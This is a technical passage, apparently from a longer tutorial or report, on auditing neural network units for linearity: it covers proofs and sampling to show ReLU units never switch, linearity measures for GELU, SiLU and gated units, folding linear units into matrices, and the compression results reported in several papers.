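| Margin | Probability of being off, if normal | Expected off tokens per million, if normal | Largest possible probability |
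|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 32 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.3 | 3.8% |

Under the normal assumption, a margin of about 4.5 means the unit switches on about three tokens in a million, which matches the counting bound for a million tokens. The last column shows how much this estimate depends on the normal assumption, which is least reliable for rare inputs. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8 on 99.9% of tokens, and equals −5 on the remaining 0.1%, perhaps those in one unusual format. Over all tokens, the mean is 4.99 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so the margin is 5.8. The normal estimate is that the unit is off on about three tokens in a billion, but it is off on one in a thousand. An auditor can use the margin to choose candidates, but should count signs before calling a unit always on.

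### Bounds from the weights

The simplest proof uses interval arithmetic. If each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and hⱼ, the inputs form a box, and the pre-activation is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum. This is the calculation that earlier bounded mixtures of linear units. For a unit with weights wⱼ and bias b, it gives

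lowest pre-activation = b + Σ wⱼlⱼ (over wⱼ > 0) + Σ wⱼhⱼ (over wⱼ < 0).

For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let the pre-activation be 2x₁ − x₂ + 1.5. Its lowest value is 0.5, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the unit is always on. If the bias is 0.5 instead, the pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so the unit is on for some inputs and off for others.

In the first layer this bound is exact, because each input can take its worst value independently of the others. In later layers it is often too loose. Suppose two first-layer units output 2x and x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and a second-layer unit's pre-activation is the first output minus the second, plus 0.5. This equals x + 0.5, so the unit is always on. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1 and gives a lower bound of −0.5. *An analysis of optimization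 problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth for this reason.

Other methods track some of these dependencies. One of them, CROWN, bounds each unit by linear functions of the network's input, which would settle the example above. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) applies CROWN to a small network and proves that three of its ReLU units are always on and one is always off.

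Programs that verify properties of neural networks use such bounds to save work. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that they sort ReLU units into active, inactive and unstable ones. "Unstable" means only that the bounds don't determine the unit's state, so it is not evidence that the unit switches. The number of unstable units largely determines how hard an exact analysis can become. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that the network becomes a single affine map once every unstable unit has a fixed state. With U unstable units there are up to 2ᵁ combinations of states, and in the worst case an exact method has to handle all of them.

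The earlier sign argument is a special case of the interval bound. It covers units whose inputs, weights and bias are all non-negative, so no term in the sum can be negative. It requires no sample or optimization, but it rarely applies to a transformer's MLP, because the inputs come from the residual stream and take both signs.

### Exact proofs

Interval bounds can fail to prove that a unit is always on even when it is. Exact methods find the true minimum and maximum of the unit's pre-activation. Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each earlier unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which allows linear constraints to describe the network exactly. A solver then handles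 two optimization problems per unit, one for the minimum over the chosen input domain and one for the maximum. The unit is always on if the minimum is at least zero, and dead if the maximum is at most zero.

The constraints require rough bounds on every pre-activation, usually from interval arithmetic, and loose bounds slow the solver down. Plate and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, in which the on/off variables can take any value between 0 and 1. Its bounds are still valid, so it can prove that a unit never switches, but it may leave some units undecided.

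Serra and colleagues replaced the two problems per unit with one search for the whole network. They start from the fact that it is much easier to show that a unit switches than that it doesn't: two inputs are enough for the first, while the second requires an argument about all inputs. Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Run the training set and discard every unit that is on for some images and off for others.
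2. Ask the solver for an input that puts as many of the remaining units as possible into a state not yet seen, discard those units, and repeat.
3. Stop when the solver proves that no such input exists. All units that remain never switch on the domain.

On CIFAR-10 networks, the median speed-up over the previous method was 183-fold, but search time still rises steeply with network size. For MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, the search took three to four seconds. With two layers of 800 units, the average time ranged from 38 seconds to more than 20 minutes, depending on how strongly training had penalized large weights. In one setting with five layers of 100 units on CIFAR-10, four of five runs exceeded the three-hour limit. Serra and colleagues state that the method is not applicable to very large networks.

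Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, used sampling and proof to find units that never switch in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system has 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Over the whole input domain, 4.2% of units never switched. Lahav and Katz then cut the domain into 32,768 equal pieces and analysed a random sample of 50. On average, about 70% of units never switched within a piece, so a proof that a unit never switches is informative only if its domain is stated.

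It also makes sense to use the slowest method last. Within these smaller pieces, mixed-integer programming with a ten-second limit per query proved that 68.5% of units never switch. Running 100,000 random inputs through the network then showed that another 26.4% do switch. That left about 5% for Marabou, a formal verification program. With up to four hours per query, Marabou proved that a further 1.7% never switch.

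These limits still exclude language models. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, published in September 2026, even state-of-the-art solvers can handle only relatively small networks with a few hidden layers. The paper therefore uses a sample to find units that almost never switch, in addition to rigorous bounds on their pre-activations.

### Normalized inputs

An auditor can avoid the problem of depth by looking at one MLP block and treating its input as any vector that normalization allows. RMS normalization, which many current language models use, rescales the vector to length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Let w be a unit's incoming weights after they have absorbed these factors, and b its bias. The dot product of w with a vector of length √d is lowest when the vector points exactly opposite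 to w, where it equals −√d‖w‖. The unit is therefore on for every possible input if

b > √d‖w‖.

With d = 512 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, the bias must exceed 11.3. Layer normalization, an older method, also adds a learned constant vector. That vector's dot product with the unit's original weights counts towards b, so a unit can have an effective bias even if the MLP has no bias terms.

If b is zero, no proof can show that a unit never switches over all input directions. Reversing the input vector reverses the sign of the pre-activation, so a unit that is on for one vector is off for the opposite one. Such a unit can be always on only if every real input has a positive dot product with w, which excludes half of all directions. The average input, which is the component the inputs share, must then also have a positive dot product with w, large enough to outweigh the variation along w on every input.

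Suppose every normalized input has a cosine of at least 0.8 with some common direction, so it is at most about 37 degrees from that direction. If a unit's weight vector w has a cosine above 0.6 with the same direction, w is less than about 53 degrees from it. The angle between w and any input is then less than 90 degrees, so the dot product is positive and the unit is on.

This proof depends on a measurement, because the auditor knows only from a sample that the inputs stay within 37 degrees. The statistical bound for counting applies to that measurement too, as does the caution about tokens from one document. But a single test now covers every unit whose weights are close enough to the common direction. The auditor therefore does not need to correct for the number of units, as long as they fix the direction and the limit of 0.8 before looking at the sample.

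### Sources of error

A large sample can still contain very little of some kinds of text. If source code makes up 0.1% of a million tokens, only 1,000 tokens are code. If a unit never switches on those tokens, the upper bound on how often it switches on code is still 0.3%, even if the tokens are independent. The bound for the whole mixture is a thousand times lower. Separate counts for each language and type of text show such gaps.

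Synthetic inputs can hide units that never switch on real data, or make units that do switch look constant. Random vectors with a mean of zero have no common component, so a unit without a bias is on for half of them, even if it is on for all real text. An auditor who fed such vectors into an MLP block would miss every such unit. Random inputs may also never produce the rare pattern that turns a unit off. Ito and colleagues sampled Gaussian vectors because an attacker could send these to a network, but the frequencies they measured may not match those on the images of digits and clothing that the networks learned to classify.

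Proofs over a box have a similar weakness. The box for MNIST contains every combination of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Most of these combinations look like noise, and a unit may switch for some of these noise images but never for digits. Serra and colleagues restricted the sum of the pixel values to between 15 and 320, the range in the data, instead of 0 to 784. This excluded many unrealistic images and shortened the typical running time by about 18%.

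Rounding can change the sign of a pre-activation close to zero. Between 8 and 16, the bfloat16 number format, common in language models, can represent only multiples of 1/16. If a unit has a bias of 10 and a dot product of −9.98, the true pre-activation is 0.02, but rounding turns the dot product into −10 and the sum into 0. An auditor should therefore count signs at the precision the model runs at. The auditor should also treat a proof as unsettled if its lower bound is barely above zero, since solvers also round numbers and accept small violations of their constraints.

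Finally, testing only whether a unit switches doesn't separate linear units, which are always on, from dead ones, which are always off. Serra and colleagues counted both kinds in their percentages of never-switching units, while Lahav and Katz report them separately. Over the whole domain of ACAS Xu, 4% of units were always off and only 0.2% were always on, so treating every never-switching unit as linear would have overstated the number of linear units about twentyfold. On the smaller pieces of the domain, about 21% of the never-switching units were always on.

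## Measuring linearity with smooth and gated activations

GELU and SiLU units bend gradually, so counting the signs of their pre-activations is not enough to tell how linear they are. A unit can be measurably curved even if its pre-activation is positive on every token, or almost linear even if its pre-activation constantly crosses zero. Current language models seldom use ReLU, so an auditor usually needs to measure how linear each unit is.

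### The linear share

The *linear share* of a unit is the fraction of its output variance that the best affine function of its pre-activation explains. If αz + β is the line with the smallest mean squared error on the data, then

linear share = 1 − E[(f(z) − αz − β)²] / Var f(z).

Least squares gives the slope α = Cov(f(z), z) / Var z, and the linear share equals the squared correlation between z and f(z). One pass over the data is enough to compute this share for every unit. A unit is near-linear with tolerance δ if its linear share is at least 1 − δ. An always-on ReLU unit has a linear share of 1, while a dead unit's share is undefined because its output has zero variance.

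If z follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope has a simple form. The normal density p satisfies (z − μ)p(z) = −σ²p′(z), so integration by parts gives

Cov(f(z), z) = ∫ f(z)(z − μ)p(z) dz = σ² ∫ f′(z)p(z) dz = σ² E[f′(z)].

This is Stein's lemma. After division by σ², it means that the best slope is the average slope of the activation function over the data. It follows that

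linear share = σ² E[f′(z)]² / Var f(z).

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses the lemma to fit linear and quadratic functions to whole networks, and derives the averages needed for ReLU and GELU. ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the probability that the unit is on, Φ(μ/σ). For σ = 1, its mean output is μΦ(μ) + φ(μ), where φ is the standard normal density, and its mean squared output is (μ² + 1)Φ(μ) + μφ(μ). At μ = 0, the average slope is 1/2 and the output variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The linear share is therefore 0.25/0.341, the 73% given earlier.

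For GELU with σ = 1, the average slope is Φ(μ/√2) + μφ(μ/√2)/(2√2). The variance requires a longer formula or numerical integration, and SiLU requires numerical integration for both the slope and the variance. The table gives the percentage of output variance that the best-fitting line does not explain when σ = 1.

| Mean of z | Inputs with z below 0 | Missed, ReLU | Missed, GELU | Missed, SiLU |
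|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 63% | 75% | 56% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 28% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.54% | 0.67% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

A loose threshold therefore classifies many units as linear, including ReLU units that are off half the time. Even a threshold of 95% admits ReLU units with normally distributed pre-activations that are off on up to 14% of inputs, and a threshold of 99% admits ones that are off on almost 4%. A high linear share is thus poor evidence that a ReLU unit never switches.

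The percentages in the top row, at mean −1, are much higher than those at mean 1 only because the output varies less there. The line's squared error is the same at both means, since all three functions satisfy f(−z) = f(z) − z. A nearly dead unit can therefore have a very low linear share while adding little nonlinearity to the layer.

These figures assume normally distributed pre-activations, but real ones often have several peaks or a long tail. An auditor with a sample doesn't need the assumption, because the squared correlation is valid for any distribution. The formulas are still useful for checking code and judging what a threshold admits. If the whole input vector x is normally distributed, no affine function of x fits the unit better than the best line in z. On other data, coordinates of x that don't enter z may help predict f(z), so a fit on x can exceed the linear share.

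### Straight arm or short interval

A smooth unit can be nearly linear either because its pre-activations lie far out on the straight arm to the right or because they stay within a short interval. In a short interval, the error depends on the curvature there. For a normal distribution with a small standard deviation σ, a Taylor expansion around the mean μ gives the missed fraction as approximately

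½σ² (f″(μ)/f′(μ))².

For a GELU unit with mean 0 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.3%, and the exact figure is 1.2%. The unit's pre-activation is negative on half its inputs, but its linear share is nearly 99%. A ReLU unit with the same pre-activations has a nonlinear share of 27%.

The approximation fails where the slope is zero. GELU has its minimum near z = −0.75, and a unit whose pre-activation stays close to that point has a linear share close to zero. With σ = 0.1, however, the unit's output varies by only about 0.003, so replacing it with a constant would introduce little error.

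*From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023) uses a different linearity score, based on how well an affine map transforms the input distribution into the output distribution. This score also depends on the mean and spread of the inputs. ReLU appears nonlinear only in a narrow range of inputs, while GELU appears nonlinear in a wide one. An auditor therefore can't look up a single degree of linearity for an activation function, because none exists.

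A unit on the straight arm stops being nearly linear only when its pre-activation falls too low, while a unit in a short interval does so when its pre-activation moves far in either direction. If an engineer mixes units on the straight arm, a larger bias shift makes the mixtures more linear. Mixtures of units in a short interval must also stay within a short range, which may require smaller incoming weights and correspondingly larger outgoing ones. The mean and standard deviation of z are enough to distinguish the two cases.

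### Errors at the output

The linear share compares a unit's error with the unit's own variance, but the rest of the model receives that error multiplied by the unit's outgoing weights and added to the errors of other units. Let eᵢ(x) be unit i's deviation from its line on input x, and let Bᵢ be its vector of outgoing weights. Replacing a group of units with their lines produces a mean squared change in the block's output equal to the sum of E[eᵢeⱼ] Bᵢ·Bⱼ over all i and j in the group, including i = j.

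The terms for different units can cancel, as they do in the linear pair relu(z) − relu(−z), or add up. Suppose 100 units have the same outgoing weights and uncorrelated linear parts, and error accounts for 1% of each unit's variance. If the errors are also uncorrelated, they account for 1% of the group's variance. If the errors are identical, perhaps because one kind of text pushes every unit off the straight part of its activation function, they account for about half.

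Later layers may then amplify the error or be unaffected by it, so the auditor should also compare the model's predictions before and after the replacement. The two kinds of measurement can give different results. Belrose and Rigg fitted a linear function to a small digit classifier at many points during training. Over the first few hundred steps, the fraction of unexplained variance fell, but the distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and those of the linear fit did not. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) measures error by its effect and finds most MLP computations near-linear, though this result is for whole layers, not single units.

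An average can also hide a rare, large deviation. The earlier ReLU unit has a pre-activation that is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, except on rare tokens, where it equals −5. If these make up one token in 10,000, the linear share is 99.6%. On the rare tokens, the best line predicts an output of about −4.9, but the unit outputs 0, an error six times the standard deviation of the unit's output.

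*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports a similar pattern for whole layers. The layers of every tested model score close to 1 on a linearity measure, but in some layers of OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, the errors have a long tail. The paper hypothesizes that a few tokens processed in a strongly nonlinear way greatly influence the model's behaviour. This is unproven, but it is a good reason to record each unit's largest deviation, multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector, together with the text that caused it.

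### Negative pre-activations

ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, but GELU and SiLU output small negative values that vary with the input. For example, SiLU gives −0.269 at −1 and −0.015 at −6.

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use this difference. In each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they picked the 1% of units whose gate pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, and set those pre-activations to zero whenever they were negative. They then gave the model pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one the higher probability. On one set of pairs, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same change to a random 1% of units lowered accuracy only to 84.1%.

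A further control set the negative pre-activations of the 40% of units closest to a normal distribution to zero, which harmed the model's general text prediction about as much as the main intervention did. Accuracy on the sentence pairs stayed at 85.9%, although scores on science and reasoning questions fell more than in the main experiment. The size of the main intervention's effect depends on the model. In Qwen3 8B, it lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs only from 84.8% to 78.6%.

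Kong and colleagues also changed the activation function for the selected units. Replacing the positive side of SiLU with a straight line made very little difference. But reversing the sign of the small negative outputs in 2% of units, without changing their size, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277.

In Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, one unit separates the word "for" from "the". Of the ten token pairs that it separates most strongly relative to their similarity, eight have negative pre-activations for both tokens, with one further below zero than the other. An audit that recorded only whether this unit's pre-activation was positive would miss most of these distinctions.

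So a smooth unit whose pre-activation is negative on all the data is not necessarily dead. A GELU unit is close to dead if its pre-activation stays below about −3. SiLU needs a lower threshold because it still outputs −0.142 at −3. At less negative pre-activations, the unit may even be nearly linear with a negative slope. For example, SiLU falls from −0.07 to −0.27 as the pre-activation rises from −4 to −1.5.

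### Gated units

A gated unit outputs f(g)·u, where g = Gᵢ·x is the gate's pre-activation and u = Uᵢ·x, the *value*, is a second linear function of the input. In SwiGLU layers, which Llama and Qwen use, f is SiLU.

If the gate stays far out on its straight arm, f(g) is close to g and the unit outputs gu. A product of two linear functions is quadratic, so a gated unit that never crosses its bend is generally not a linear unit. The expansion around the means ḡ and ū makes this precise. With g = ḡ + p and u = ū + q,

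gu = ḡū + ḡq + ūp + pq.

The first three terms are affine in the input, and the last is not. If g and u are independent and normally distributed, the best affine function of the two misses exactly the variance of pq. As a fraction of the total, this is

1 / (1 + m₁² + m₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the gate and the value, each a mean divided by a standard deviation. Suppose the value has mean zero. A gate with margin 3 is positive on all but 0.13% of inputs, yet the unit misses 10% of its variance, compared with 0.02% for a ReLU unit with the same margin. To bring the figure down to 1%, the gate's margin must be about 10. If both means are zero, the product has no linear part at all.

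One of the two factors must therefore be nearly constant. If the value u is constant, the unit is linear only where the gate's curve is straight, but if the gate is constant, the unit is linear wherever the gate is fixed. A gate fixed at −1 produces −0.269u, which is as linear in u as the output of a gate fixed at 10. For a gated unit, the auditor should measure how much f(g) varies relative to its mean, rather than how often g is positive.

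Squared ReLU, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts from the Nemotron-3 architecture, has a similar effect without a gate. An always-on unit outputs z². If its pre-activation is normally distributed with margin m, the best linear fit leaves 1/(1 + 2m²) of the variance unexplained, or about 5% at a margin of 3. A SwiGLU unit approaches the same behaviour if its gate and value weights point in the same direction. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that these weights became steadily more aligned during training, which produces very large activations. But *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined 12 models and found many units whose gate and value weights are roughly perpendicular.

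Direct measurements of gates come mostly from small models. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained SwiGLU models with 9 and 30 million parameters. Gate pre-activations exceeded 0.88 in 2.7% and 5.0% of cases, respectively, but these cases supplied 34% and 51% of the sum of squared gate outputs. The gates are therefore generally low with occasional high values, rather than constant, though a few individual gates could still hardly vary, because these figures are averages.

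The sign of a gated unit's activation is also ambiguous, since a positive output can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a unit's activations by the signs of gate and value. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a unit in the last layer whose outgoing weights promote the word "again". The gate was positive and the value negative in 67.7% of cases, even though the unit's gate and value weights are so similar that the signs would be expected to match. Both were negative in 17.3% of cases, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". The strongest activations with both factors positive followed no obvious pattern. An auditor who collected only the largest positive activations could have missed the unit's role in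 predicting "again".

### Layers without an activation function

Bilinear layers omit the activation function but keep the product, so every unit outputs exactly gu. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) compared them with SwiGLU in a small language model. The bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, while the SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.321 after the same amount of data and 1.336 after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made its gates linear during further training on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same further training with unchanged gates. Much of what a gated layer computes thus seems to depend on the multiplication rather than the gate's nonlinearity.

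The multiplication by itself can do things that no linear unit can. In one of their small models, Pearce and colleagues traced a feature that becomes active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. It needs both an input that marks the current word as a negation and an input that would otherwise make negative words such as "bad" more likely to come next. The multiplication produces this behavior because a product is large only when both factors are large.

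The phrase "linear neuron" can therefore mislead. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a layer in which a gating network chooses a few neurons for each token from a large pool. Each chosen neuron applies a linear map and no activation function. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding ReLU, GELU or Swish (another name for SiLU) to these neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. But the neurons are linear only when the gating weights are held fixed, and these weights depend on the input. Across the data, each neuron's contribution switches on and off and is multiplied by a varying score, so the neuron is not linear by the definition used for the other units here.

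### Which mixtures preserve the output

Smooth activation functions allow fewer ways to rewrite units that behave nonlinearly without changing the layer's function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that GELU units can't be rescaled the way ReLU units can. Reordering the units is therefore generally the only such rewrite a plain GELU layer allows.

Gated layers have one more exact symmetry besides reordering their units. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that multiplying a unit's value weights by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the model's output unchanged, with no change to the gate. Using −1 reverses the sign of every activation of that unit, so the sign of a gated unit's activation is a convention.

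General rotations fail because different units have different gates. Let S(x) be the diagonal matrix of gate outputs f(gᵢ), and let U contain the value weights. The layer contributes B S(x) U x. If an engineer replaces U by CU and B by BC⁻¹, the contribution becomes

B C⁻¹ S(x) C U x,

which is guaranteed to equal the original only if C⁻¹S(x)C = S(x). This requires Cᵢⱼ(f(gᵢ) − f(gⱼ)) = 0 for every pair of units and every input, so C may mix two units only if their gates always produce the same number. With gate outputs of 1 and 3, for instance, mixing the values u₁ and u₂ equally would give both the same gate strength on average and introduce terms such as 3u₁ that the original layer lacks. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) likewise finds that SwiGLU units have a permutation symmetry but not a rotation symmetry.

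Units that do share a gate can be mixed by any invertible matrix. Synchronized ReLU units can be mixed in a similar way, but here the matrix may have negative entries and no bias shift is necessary, because the layer doesn't clip the values. Units with constant gates can also be mixed by any invertible matrix C, even if the constants differ. If S is the diagonal matrix of gate values and none of them is zero, changing the outgoing weights from B to B S C⁻¹ S⁻¹ exactly compensates for changing the value weights from U to CU. Gated units with constant gates can therefore be rotated freely even in a model without biases. When the gates are only nearly constant, the error grows with their variation and with the size of the values.

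Bilinear units can also be rewritten without changing the layer's output, even when their gates aren't constant. If two units output x₁² and x₂² and have the same outgoing weights, their total contribution depends on x₁² + x₂², which stays the same under any rotation of the two axes. A bilinear layer's effect on one output direction is a quadratic function xᵀQx, and many different sets of units can produce the same matrix Q, so Pearce and colleagues analyse the eigenvectors of Q instead of the individual units. Bilinear units can't be rewritten as freely as linear ones, because the new units must match Q for every output direction at once. If the two units above had linearly independent outgoing weights, the layer would output x₁² and x₂² separately, and rotating the axes would generally change its output.

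## Folding linear units together to test the finding

If every unit on an auditor's list is always on, the auditor can *fold* the group, replacing it with one matrix and one constant, without changing the network's output on the data. The auditor can then compare the folded network with the original on new inputs. This tests all the units at once and, unlike a count of signs, shows how much a mistake in the list would affect the output.

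### The procedure

As before, let A, a and B contain only the rows, entries and columns for the suspected units. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the always-on units from the dead ones, and delete the dead ones.
2. Compute the matrix M = BA and the constant m = Ba.
3. Delete the always-on units and add Mx + m to the block's output.
4. Run both networks on inputs that played no part in finding the units, and compare the results.
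5. If the results differ, give the units with the largest errors their ReLUs back and repeat the comparison on further new inputs.

The two units from the earlier example, x₁ + 5 and x₂ + 5 with outgoing weights 2 and 1, fold into 2x₁ + x₂ + 15. The folded form is exact while both inputs stay between −3 and 3. At x₁ = −6 and x₂ = 0, the first unit is off, so the original network outputs 5 and the folded one outputs 3.

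For a near-linear GELU or SiLU unit, the best-fitting line αᵢz + βᵢ replaces z. The unit then adds αᵢBᵢAᵢ to the matrix and Bᵢ(αᵢaᵢ + βᵢ) to the constant. A gated unit whose gate output stays close to a constant s adds s times the product of its outgoing and value weights to the matrix.

The second step needs more numerical precision than the model often runs at. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, compared folded and unfolded versions of Falcon-7B, a language model with GELU units. Computing the folded matrices in bfloat16 raised perplexity from 7.184 to 7.369. In float16 and in 32-bit precision, perplexity stayed within 0.002 of the unfolded value. An auditor who folds in bfloat16 could mistake this rounding error for the effect of units that switch.

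### Where the map can go

The simplest place for M is a skip path, a connection that carries the block's input around the hidden layer. *Linearity-based neural network compression* uses such connections. A transformer already has a residual connection around each MLP, but it carries the vector unchanged and, in most current models, from before normalization. M therefore needs its own path from the normalized input. A skip path is the best choice for a test because it removes every suspected ReLU and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

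In a plain feed-forward network, B and c are the next layer's weights and biases. If every unit in a layer is always on or dead, the next layer can take x directly as input, with weights BA and biases Ba + c, and the hidden layer can be removed. Serra and colleagues do this in their compression algorithm, LEO++.

When only part of a layer is linear, LEO++ deletes the dead units and keeps just enough of the always-on units to reconstruct the others. If the incoming weights of the always-on units have rank r, r of them are enough. For example, suppose the network above has a third unit, x₁ + x₂ + 12, with outgoing weight 3. Its activation equals the sum of the other two activations plus 2. The algorithm can delete it, add 3 to the outgoing weight of each of the other two units, and add 6 to the output bias. An earlier version by Kumar and colleagues checks a layer's units one at a time and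 keeps an always-on unit only if its incoming weights are linearly independent of those it has already kept. Either method suits compression better than testing, because the remaining units still have their ReLUs and the comparison may not reveal that one of them switches.

An engineer can also build new units that compute the map and always stay on. A constant bias shift keeps them on if the data is bounded. If the inputs are never negative but have no upper limit, no constant shift is large enough, and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani describe a shift that grows with the input. For a map M with K rows, one for each output, the engineer chooses a row s of non-negative weights such that adding s to any row of M leaves no negative entries. K units then apply the summed rows to the input x, another unit computes s·x, and the next layer subtracts s·x from each of the K activations.

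For instance, let the rows of M be (2, −1) and (−3, 4). Adding s = (3, 1) to each gives the new rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). At x = (1, 2), the three units output 5, 10 and 5. Subtracting the third output from the first two gives 0 and 5, the same values as the original rows. None of the three units can switch off for any non-negative x.

### When folding saves parameters

Suppose a layer has p inputs, q outputs and n linear units. Removing these units saves n(p + 1 + q) parameters, and a skip path adds pq, so the fold makes the network smaller only if

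n > pq / (p + 1 + q).

With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, folding must replace at least 50 linear units to avoid adding parameters. In a plain network whose layers all have the same width, about half of a layer must be linear. The fraction is smaller in a transformer's MLP because its hidden layer is wider than its input and output. In the original transformer, 256 of the 2,048 hidden units are enough, and folding all 2,048 would remove about 87.5% of the block's weights. Replacing linear units with new units that stay on saves parameters whenever there are fewer new units than old ones.

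None of this matters for a test, since an auditor can accept a temporarily larger network. It did matter for *Linearity-based neural network compression*, which folds every unit that is on for at least a given share of a sample. The experiments started with units that were on for every input and lowered the threshold in steps of 5 percentage points. In two fully connected networks, one trained on Titanic passenger data and the other on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the skip paths at first made the models larger. The models returned to their original size only at thresholds of 60% and 55%, by which point the loss had risen.

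Once the method folded only the layers where the inequality held, it saved about 10% of the parameters with no change in performance and up to a third with a small increase in loss. It also reduced a Fashion-MNIST network from 1.60 million parameters to 1.45 million without changing the accuracy, after another method had already removed the least active units. The two methods hardly interfere with each other because folding targets the most active units.

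The same paper compressed 61 networks for different classification tasks to 75%, 50% and 25% of their original size. Most kept their accuracy at 25%, though a few lost up to 50 percentage points. These reductions don't measure how many units were linear. In the first two networks, the loss stayed flat down to thresholds of 70% and 60%, so the method was folding units that could be off on 30% or 40% of inputs. The results show that many small networks can lose much of their nonlinearity without becoming less accurate, perhaps because the tasks are easy.

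Serra and colleagues compressed only units they had proved never switch, so their networks computed exactly the same function afterwards. For MNIST classifiers, they could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections if training had included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that was mild enough not to reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing. These figures include dead units as well as merged ones.

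Hu and colleagues fold language models whose units are not linear on all of their inputs. Their system, TARDIS, fits a straight line to each GELU unit over the range where most of its pre-activations fall, and folds all the lines into one matrix. It uses a compressed copy of the incoming weights to predict which units are outside their range on the current token, then subtracts those units' linear contributions and adds their true ones. With 70% fewer MLP parameters, Falcon-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.6 to 7.3, and with 80% fewer it rose to 13.4.

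These corrections are essential. When Hu and colleagues replaced GELU in Falcon-7B with a straight line everywhere, accuracy on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell from about 75% to zero. A good score for a system like TARDIS therefore isn't evidence that the folded units are linear, because the system corrects exactly those units that stop being linear. An auditor who uses similar software to test whether units are linear must turn the corrections off. The method also fails for gated layers. Hu and colleagues calculate that applying it to LLaMA-2-7B would multiply the number of parameters by 254.

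### The error of a wrong guess

For a single ReLU unit, the error of folding is the −o·relu(−z) given earlier, where o is the outgoing weight, so it is zero wherever the unit is on. In the example above, the first unit had pre-activation −1 and outgoing weight 2, which accounts for the difference of −2. For a whole group, the block's output changes by

−Σ Bᵢ relu(−zᵢ).

The auditor can calculate this sum from the original network's pre-activations, without building the folded network, and can see which units contribute most to it. If the auditor deleted a unit as dead but it is on, the output changes by −Bᵢ relu(zᵢ) instead.

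Later layers act on this change, so the auditor also needs to run the folded model to the end. Comparing only the two networks' top predictions can miss large errors. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani use a standard argument to show that the top prediction stays the same if no score changes by more than ε and the top score leads by more than 2ε. With a lead of 5, every score could be wrong by 2.4 and the two networks would still agree. Comparing the scores or the predicted probabilities reveals such errors.

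A fold can also match the original because the group hardly affects the output. To rule this out, the auditor can fix each unit in the group at its average activation and measure how much the output changes. Suppose this raises the model's loss by 0.001 and folding raises it by 0.0005. Despite its small error, the fold has failed to reproduce half of the group's effect on the loss. If fixing the units raises the loss by 0.5 instead, the same folding error is strong evidence that the group acts linearly on these inputs.

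### A merge with a proof

The two task families mentioned earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra either proved or guessed that units stay on, come from WEBench, a benchmark by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani. In both, the model had to merge two classifiers of cat and dog breeds without seeing any photographs, and it could run a network at most 50 times.

In the first task, Case S8, the two classifiers shared an encoder that turned a photograph into 128 features. Each had its own head, a layer of 128 ReLU units followed by scores for six to nine breeds. The merged head could have between 52 and 128 hidden units, depending on the version. It had to agree with each original head on at least 90% of several hundred held-out photographs, with a margin for sampling error.

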